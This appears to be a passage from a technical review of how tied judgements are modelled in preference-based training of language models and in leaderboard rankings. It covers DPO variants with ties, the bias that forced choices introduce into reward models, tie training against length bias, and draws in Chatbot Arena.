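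The French results are less favourable. Ordinary DPO with ties had the highest score of any method, 39.1, on BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a reference translation. The Rao–Kupper run with the best BLEURT score had a BLEU score of 31.4, and its translations were 20% too long. On this task, adding ties to ordinary DPO did almost no harm.

The equivalence above helps explain why the Davidson version did better than ordinary DPO with ties. Runs with matching values of β (0.2 for Davidson against 0.1 for ordinary DPO, and so on) have the same loss on average if the tie labels are random. In Chinese, the Davidson version still scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher in all five matching pairs of runs. The most likely cause is the noise from giving each tied pair a single winner, especially since the program processed only four pairs at a time. If so, entering each tied pair in both directions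 would remove most of the harm.

The summary data also show that people's forced choices on tied pairs carried no detectable information. When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair, ordinary DPO won 60.9% of comparisons, against 58.6% with the original labels.

The published version, from NeurIPS 2025, reports further gains over DPO in translation and mathematics. According to the conference slides, two translations tie if different quality measures disagree about which is better, and two solutions to a school mathematics problem tie if all eight sampled solutions were correct. The loss treats both kinds of tie as equality, although the first resembles an assessor's inability to compare two items and the second is a tie on a coarse right-or-wrong scale.

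*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also extends the Bradley–Terry model to three outcomes, to handle noisy labels as well as frequent ties.

### What forced choices do to a reward model

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider people who must choose between two answers even when they would rather declare a tie. They assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. The share choosing the first answer is then P(win) + ½P(tie), which is closer to one half than Bradley–Terry would predict from the true scores. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore underestimates the difference between the answers' scores.

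If equally good answers would tie with probability t, their formula implies that the model learns about 1 − t² times the true difference when that difference is small. With t = 1/2, small differences shrink by about a quarter, and a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77. At this value of t, no difference shrinks by more than 0.51 in absolute terms, so large differences shrink by only a small proportion.

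This bias makes small improvements count for too little compared with large ones when developers weigh the reward against the penalty for drift, although it never reverses the order of two answers.

The size of the bias depends on whether people who would have tied choose at random when forced to pick. If they still lean slightly towards the answer that felt better, as the Rao–Kupper model allows, their forced choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is no bias. The truth probably lies between these two cases and differs from pair to pair. In the line experiment described earlier, forced choices between lines one pixel apart were no better than guessing.

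Liu and colleagues ran several experiments:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Correcting the bias, 160-million-parameter model | accuracy on held-out choices rose from 53.3% to 60.4% |
| The same correction, 2.8-billion-parameter model | won 55.8% of decided comparisons with ordinary DPO according to Llama 3, 53.7% according to Qwen2 |
| Adding ties labelled by Llama 3 or Qwen2 | win rate over ordinary DPO rose with the share of tied pairs |

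The gain in the first row is hard to attribute to the correction. As the paper describes the method, each step calculates the true difference from the model's current one and passes that larger number to the ordinary loss. Training then fits the larger number to people's choices, which makes the model's own difference smaller than it would be without the correction. In the example above, it would end at 0.58, further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 0.77. A working correction would reduce the difference before passing it to the loss. Unless the code differs from the paper's description, something else improved the accuracy.

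The last row, where the training data contained only ties and the tied version won most clearly, has a simpler explanation. Every margin is zero before training starts, so the Rao–Kupper loss is already at its minimum and the model doesn't change. Ordinary DPO, meanwhile, trains on labels that are close to random. The experiment shows that training on such labels can make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the tied version learned anything from the ties.

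The tests in the second row also discarded the judges' own ties before computing the win rates.

Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both say they used artificial ties because, in 2024, they could not find a substantial set of training comparisons in which people had been allowed to declare ties. One alternative is to use graded ratings, such as the HelpSteer ratings of each answer's helpfulness and verbosity. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra point out that ratings of different qualities are linked, since a person may mark an accurate answer as unhelpful because it is too long. Turning the ratings into wins and losses for each quality separately hides this link, but they tested their approach on film ratings, so its benefit for reward models is still unmeasured. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a related approach, with a probabilistic reward model that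 includes Bradley–Terry as a special case.

### Ties as a way to remove bad habits

Tied pairs can also help stop a model from learning to favour irrelevant features. If people reward accuracy, but accurate answers in the training data also tend to be long, a model trained on these comparisons will learn to favour length as well. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, prove for a simplified linear model that this happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers, either with a random winner or entered in both directions, and leave the loss unchanged.

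It works because the loss changes the model more after a confident mistake than after a confident correct prediction. If two answers are equally accurate but the model scores the longer one higher by 2, a label favouring the longer answer pushes the model towards length with a strength of 0.12, while a label favouring the shorter one pushes it away with a strength of 0.88. On average, the model's preference for length shrinks until it reaches zero.

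Thornley and colleagues tested this by training a small language model (Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters) to recommend hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number and the size of the lobby were almost perfectly correlated with quality.

| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
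|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Each entry is the share of recommendations that were correct. The last two rows use equal amounts of data, so extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test, a small neural network was about 25% accurate when the correlation reversed, whether it trained on 2,000 or 128,000 clear pairs. Making a quarter of the data ties raised its accuracy to about 70%.

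These results are compatible with the finding that ties harm ordinary DPO, because Chen and colleagues tested their models on tasks like those in training, where a feature that merely accompanies quality still helps. Relying on such a feature hurts performance when its correlation with quality changes.

Later papers choose or label ties more deliberately. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) defines a tie as two answers with identical relevant features and different irrelevant ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie in favour of the answer that goes against the style preferred in clear pairs, and weights these labels so that the average style difference starts at zero. This method requires the developer to know which style to correct, whereas random labels also work on features that nobody has identified.

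The hotel experiment's main weakness as a guide to human ties is that it used a known formula for quality. A person who likes long answers may call a long, slightly inaccurate answer equal to a short, accurate one. Training the model to be indifferent between them teaches it her trade-off between length and accuracy. Tied pairs remove a preference for length only if the people who declare the ties don't share it, or if the answers are shown to be equally good by a better check than their impression.

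### What a draw on a leaderboard means

A leaderboard ranks models, but people compare single answers. Two answers to "What is the capital of France?" can be equally good even if one model is far better than the other. The distinction between tied answers and tied models is the same as that between a tie in one person's judgement and a tie in the consensus. Counting a tie as half a win for each model obscures this distinction.

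Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 search models and 30,000 between 17 models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% were draws. They went through each set in chronological order and predicted each result from the current ratings. One version updated the ratings after every comparison, and another skipped the update after draws but still had to predict them.

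Ignoring draws improved accuracy for all four rating systems tested, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0%. With Chatbot Arena's version of Bradley–Terry, for example, accuracy on the search models rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random made almost no difference.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Draws were less common only in the most unequal tenth of comparisons, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. They conclude that draws mostly reflect the question rather than equality between the models.

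The evidence about easy questions is persuasive, but the evidence about ratings is weaker than it looks, because Davidson's model also predicts a nearly flat draw rate unless the items are far apart (see the earlier table of predicted tie rates). If equally strong language models draw 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 0.96 times that rate when one language model wins twice as often as the other, and 0.91 times when it wins three times as often. These ratios are similar to those Tang and colleagues found.

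The gain from ignoring draws may also be due more to counting them as half-wins, which shrinks the leader's odds, than to the draws themselves. If one model wins 60% of decided comparisons and 35% of all comparisons are draws, half-wins cut its lead from 70 points to 45 on the Elo scale that leaderboards use. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in threshold for draws, had the smallest average gain, 0.5%, though another system gained only slightly more.

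Counting ties as half-wins distorts the order of the models less. In this example, both treatments show which model is ahead about equally clearly for a given number of comparisons. The order can be wrong when some models tie more often than others, as with X and Y in the earlier example.

Giving draws their own probability in the model removes the need to drop or split them. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, built such a model for Chatbot Arena data and report that its "factored" treatment of ties significantly improves the fit. Their model also estimates how the chatbots' performances vary together, which helps sort the chatbots into tiers. Tang and colleagues' findings suggest adding the question's difficulty, so that a draw on an easy question counts as weaker evidence that two chatbots are equal.

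### Whether to collect ties

The earlier arguments for forcing a choice, that it prevents lazy ties and captures slight preferences, are stronger here than in a survey of ten kinds of sushi. Each judgement compares only two answers, developers pay for each judgement, and slight preferences may agree across thousands of similar pairs. A developer who plans to discard close pairs anyway loses little by forbidding ties, provided there is another way to identify those pairs.

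Two points count against it. Reversing people's choices on the closest summaries had no detectable effect, so at least some forced choices are nearly worthless. Thornley and colleagues also argue that an irrelevant feature such as length is most likely to decide the choice when a pair is close. This kind of bias doesn't average out with more data.

On balance, developers should let people declare ties, then ask a random sample of those who do which answer they would take, as has been suggested for surveys. Their choices would show whether any remaining preference simply follows length. Developers should also divide the tie option into "both good", "both bad" and "I can't judge", which are easy to offer, because only the first two describe answers of similar quality. Tie rates also vary between judges here. Users of Chatbot Arena declare draws in over 30% of comparisons, whereas Llama 3 and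 Qwen2, when prompted to judge whether two answers were "equally good", labelled only about 0.5% and 2% of the pairs in a standard training set that way.

The simplest sensible way to train on tied pairs is to enter each pair twice, once with each response as the winner. Picking one winner arbitrarily adds noise, and dropping the pair discards data that might help keep the model from learning irrelevant features. The evidence for this is still indirect, because the experiments used ties that a program selected or constructed. A direct test would give the same pairs to two groups of people, one with a tie option and one without, train a model on each group's answers, and compare the models on prompts unlike those in training.
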